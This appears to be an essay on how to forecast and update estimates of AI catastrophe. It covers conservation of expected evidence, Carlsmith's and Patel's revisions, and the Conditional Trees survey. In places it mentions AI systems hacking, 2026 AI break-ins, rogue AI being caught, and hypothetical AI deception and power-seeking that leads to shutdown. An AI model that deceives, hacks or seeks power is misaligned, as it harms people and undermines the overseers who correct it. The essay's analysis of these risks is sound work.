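Robins averaged estimates of different outcomes. Robins's 42.22% is for doom, which may or may not mean extinction, and the superforecasters' 0.88% is for AI killing at least a tenth of humanity. An engineered plague could kill that many people without preventing a recovery.

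The mismatch was worse in 2025, when Robins relied on a study that counted only extinction or a collapse almost as complete. A participant in the study replied that their p(doom) was 20% to 30%, but their estimate for literal extinction was below 5%. Another commenter was surprised because they had assumed that losing control to AI would lead to extinction and that most people agreed.

The dates don't match either. Robins's inside view is built on AI arriving by 2040, but the same survey gave superforecasters' medians only for 2030, 2050 and 2100. How much the choice matters depends on the method of averaging:

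| Superforecasters' median | Linear average | Log-odds average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% by 2030 | 16.9% | 1.4% |
| 0.88% by 2050 | 17.4% | 4.9% |
| 2.4% by 2100 | 18.3% | 8.7% |

The linear average hardly changes because Robins's 42.22% contributes 16.9 points whatever the superforecasters think. If they had said one in a billion, the linear average would still be 16.9%, but the log-odds average would fall to about one in 285,000. A single overconfident source can therefore distort the log-odds average much more, so anyone who prefers it has to be especially careful that the estimates are for the same outcome by the same date.

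### Discounting for evidence that hasn't arrived

A forecaster might also lower an estimate because better evidence will probably be reassuring. Whether this is legitimate depends on conservation of expected evidence, the rule that today's estimate must equal the average of the estimates the forecaster might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is.

Joe Carlsmith, who wrote the six-premise estimate, gives an example in a later essay. Someone thinks there is an 80% chance that the next major AI model will be "scary smart". They would put the risk of doom at 50% if it is and at 10% if it isn't. Their estimate today should be

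0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

The 42% already accounts for the chance that the model will disappoint, so they can't lower it for that reason or raise it to 50% just because the model will probably impress them.

Even so, this person has an 80% chance of becoming more worried. *Rational predictions often update predictably* (Lewis, 2023) explains that a rational forecast can be likely to move in a particular direction, as long as the average of its possible future values equals its current value. Suppose an event can happen only once and has a 1% chance of happening in each of the next ten years, for a total of 10%. After a quiet first year, the chance that it happens in the remaining nine is 9 ÷ 99, or 9.1%. The forecaster is 99% sure that the estimate will fall from 10% to 9.1%, and the 1% chance of it jumping to 100% makes up the difference. Forecasts with a deadline often drift like this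 even when the forecaster has made no mistake.

Worry about AI can drift upwards for a similar reason. Carlsmith borrows an example from Katja Grace, another AI researcher, about someone in a boat who thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill them, so their risk of dying is 8%. They will probably see no sign, and then the risk rises to 10%, even though they still expect to survive.

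Nuño Sempere's estimate fits this pattern. If there is a 40% chance that people can build power-seeking AI by 2070, and a 25% chance of doom if they can, then Sempere's 10% estimate has a 40% chance of rising to 25%. That rise would not be a reason to think 10% had been too low.

The rule does limit the chance people can give to a large rise in their estimate. Nobody should give more than a 1 in x chance to their estimate growing x times larger, because otherwise the average of their future estimates would be higher than their present one. Someone who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 1% can give at most a 10% chance to ever reaching 10%. If they suspect that a very impressive AI model would frighten them into saying 10%, they have to think such a model unlikely or raise their estimate now.

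Carlsmith found that he had broken this rule himself. In 2021 he gave a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that the relevant AI systems would be feasible by then. These numbers implied that he would be about 92% confident of avoiding catastrophe once such systems were possible. When he imagined facing machines that were better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be more frightened than that, and he soon more than doubled his estimate. He doesn't think people should always trust what they will feel later, since someone with a phobia of flying can know they will panic on the plane without having any reason to expect a crash.

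Robins's estimate grew about fivefold in a year, so in 2025 Robins should have given at most a 19% chance to new evidence causing such a rise. But most of the rise came from correcting a method, and that limit isn't a reason to keep a mistake. Carlsmith advises people who find that an old number was far too low to admit the error rather than stay close to the old number to look consistent.

The same reasoning can show whether someone's estimate changes too much. *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* argues that a rational person could move by about one percentage point in most weeks, though it advises against trying to. The mathematics supports this for middling estimates. If a forecaster is rational, the squares of all their future changes should add up, on average, to at most p × (1 − p), where p is the present estimate. At 20%, that limit is 0.16. A one-point change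 has a square of 0.0001, so the forecaster could make one every week for about 30 years before reaching the limit. At 1%, they would reach it in about two years. Someone who starts at 20% and swings between 20% and 30% depending on their mood would reach it in 16 swings, because each has a square of 0.01.

### Why worry about speculative risks should usually shrink

*We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* gives a more specific argument that today's worry about AI will probably look excessive later. It argues that a person who first hears of a plausible threat to humanity's survival might reasonably give a 10% chance that it is a major one. If they could then study it properly, there would be about a 90% chance that they would become less worried. Researchers can study climate change using tested models and records of past temperature changes. The post argues that people studying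 misaligned AI have mostly had rough analogies and abstract arguments with vague terms such as "intelligence". The person's estimate for climate change therefore falls while their estimate for AI stays near 10%, and AI ranks high among their worries partly because it is hard to study.

In the comments, the post's author compares this to two slot machines. Each has a 10% chance of always paying and a 90% chance of never paying, and the player can't see the winnings. The first machine has a model number, so the player can phone the manufacturer, who will probably say that it never pays. The second has no markings, so its chance stays at 10%. The player should now prefer the second machine, although it was never more likely to pay than the first.

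This doesn't justify a discount, even for someone who accepts all of it. The 10% already averages over a 90% chance of finding no serious danger and a 10% chance of finding a terrible one. A forecaster who cuts it to 5% because they will probably be reassured later counts the reassurance twice.

But the argument can show that the starting figure is wrong. One commenter could think of many ideas that had briefly seemed like threats to humanity, and expected about 99 in 100 of them to come to nothing. If closer study lowers those 99 to 1% each and raises the last to 100%, the starting figure should be 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 100%, or about 2%. The author replied that the 10% starting figure was only for the few most plausible threats, such as nuclear war, pandemics and misaligned AI, and that a threat like the collapse of honeybees should start below 1%. Another commenter thought 50% was a sensible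 starting point for AI, because building something more powerful than people was worrying enough by itself. The post's argument is also not meant for anyone who thinks the existing arguments about AI are close to decisive.

AI has since become easier to study, and what people have learned has moved their estimates in both directions. Robins took AI systems' hacking as weak evidence that intelligence doesn't bring moral goodness. But Robins raised, from 20% to 30%, the estimated chance that people would catch and stop a rogue AI, because smaller incidents had already happened and companies and officials had responded.

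### Dwarkesh Patel changes his mind

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has published his forecasts several times, so we can check a large change of mind against the rule. In June 2025, Patel (2025) gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person can in any office work. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with his podcast, which made him expect powerful AI later than before. The models didn't improve with feedback as an employee would, and he saw no obvious way to change that. That December, he was still "moderately bearish in the short term" (Patel, 2025, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*).

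In November 2026, Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, predicted that AI would match the best human experts in every field by 2030 and perhaps as early as 2027. Earlier in the year he would have said that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. He gave several reasons:

- AI had gone from struggling with high school competition problems in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.
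- The evaluator METR spent three months inside Anthropic and found that progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of the company's own use of AI.
- Anthropic reported that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

A change this large can be rational. Suppose Patel gave superintelligence by 2030 a 25% chance in 2025 and gives it 75% now. (He didn't publish either number.) The rule allows up to a 1 in 3 chance of such a rise, so it wouldn't be surprising. If he had started at 5%, the chance of rising to 75% would have been at most 1 in 15, and we should suspect that the 5% was too low. The little he wrote suggests he started higher than that, since he described his distributions as "super wide" and called superintelligence in 2028 "totally plausible". His forecasts have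 also moved in both directions, which gives him less reason to suspect a bias than if every revision had gone the same way.

Patel's example should caution anyone who lowers an estimate because AI still needs a breakthrough. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he stands by his point about learning, saying that the missing abilities make models less productive. But he now thinks AI could speed up its own development without those abilities, because much of AI research consists of well-scoped problems of the kind that models already solve. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that AI shows little sign of asking powerful questions in mathematics. Patel answers that AI research depends less on such questions than mathematics does, because companies mainly care about whether a new method works.

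This was not an unknown unknown either, because one of the people who wrote *AI 2027* had made much the same argument in reply to Patel's forecast in June 2025. They wrote that once AI can do the work of top programmers, research will speed up so much that an advance that feels like it belongs in 2032 could come within months. Patel knew the argument and gave it more weight when the evidence changed.

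*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists many other people who revised their forecasts that month and many who remained sceptical. Most of those who revised were reacting to the same few reports, so their revisions shouldn't count as many separate pieces of evidence. The revisions are also about when powerful AI will arrive, not how dangerous it will be.

### What would change forecasters' minds

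Forecasters can say in advance which observations would change their estimates. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 24 people, mostly experts on AI and existential risk, about events that would change their estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions, then asked eight sceptical superforecasters and eleven worried experts about the most promising ones. On average, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 0.25% and the experts at 16.8%.

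The table gives each group's average chance of an event and the average factor by which its members would multiply their estimate if it happened:

| Event | Superforecasters: chance | Superforecasters: change | Experts: chance | Experts: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI systems keep many people from their money, from voting or from moving freely | 16% | × 13 | 37% | × 1.9 |
| By 2030, a top company's AI turns out to have behaved deceptively in a costly incident | 32% | × 3.2 | 66% | × 1.1 |
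| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI because it sought power | 38% | × 2.4 | 54% | × 1.4 |
| By 2070, AI spending is high, experts agree that alignment is very hard, and politicians pay too little attention | 38% | × 1.3 | 19% | × 4.2 |
| By 2070, no AI is both generally capable and aligned | 34% | × 0.8 | 46% | × 1.5 |

The superforecasters' figures in the first row can't describe any single rational person. A 16% chance of an estimate growing 13 times larger would make the average future estimate at least twice the present one, when the two should be equal. The row looks like this because it averages very different people. One superforecaster gave the event only a 0.5% chance but would have raised their estimate from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Those numbers are consistent, and they imply that half of the 0.1% depended on that one event. If 2030 passes without it, this person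 should halve their estimate.

In the last row, the two groups would move in opposite directions. The researchers suggest that the superforecasters would be reassured because they took the absence of aligned AI of this kind to mean that nobody had built such AI at all. The experts would become more worried, presumably because they thought somebody would have built it without aligning it. People need to agree on what an event like this would mean before using it as a test.

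The AI break-ins of 2026 resemble the third event, since hacking and acquiring resources are among the behaviours that count. But the question also requires developers to try to disable an AI worth more than $5 million because of what it did. If the incidents did qualify, then based on the averages in the table, the superforecasters' estimate would rise from 0.25% to about 0.6% and the experts' from 16.8% to about 24%. The gap between the two groups would widen in percentage points.

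When McCaslin and colleagues returned to seven superforecasters in early 2024, two had raised their estimates since the previous July, though none of these events had happened. One had gone from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. The remaining five hadn't changed theirs. The researchers don't know whether the two were reacting to the news or to the exercise of thinking through scenarios in detail. If it was the exercise, the two forecasters had learned nothing new about AI and were correcting their earlier estimates, as Carlsmith had.

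The samples are tiny, and none of the differences between questions was statistically significant. Still, the questions that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as popular AI questions on forecasting sites. But even the most informative question, about AI accidentally killing more than a million people by 2050 and the world failing to respond effectively, would resolve only about 6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction. For the experts, the most informative question was about aligned AI in 2070, which would resolve about 15% of their uncertainty.
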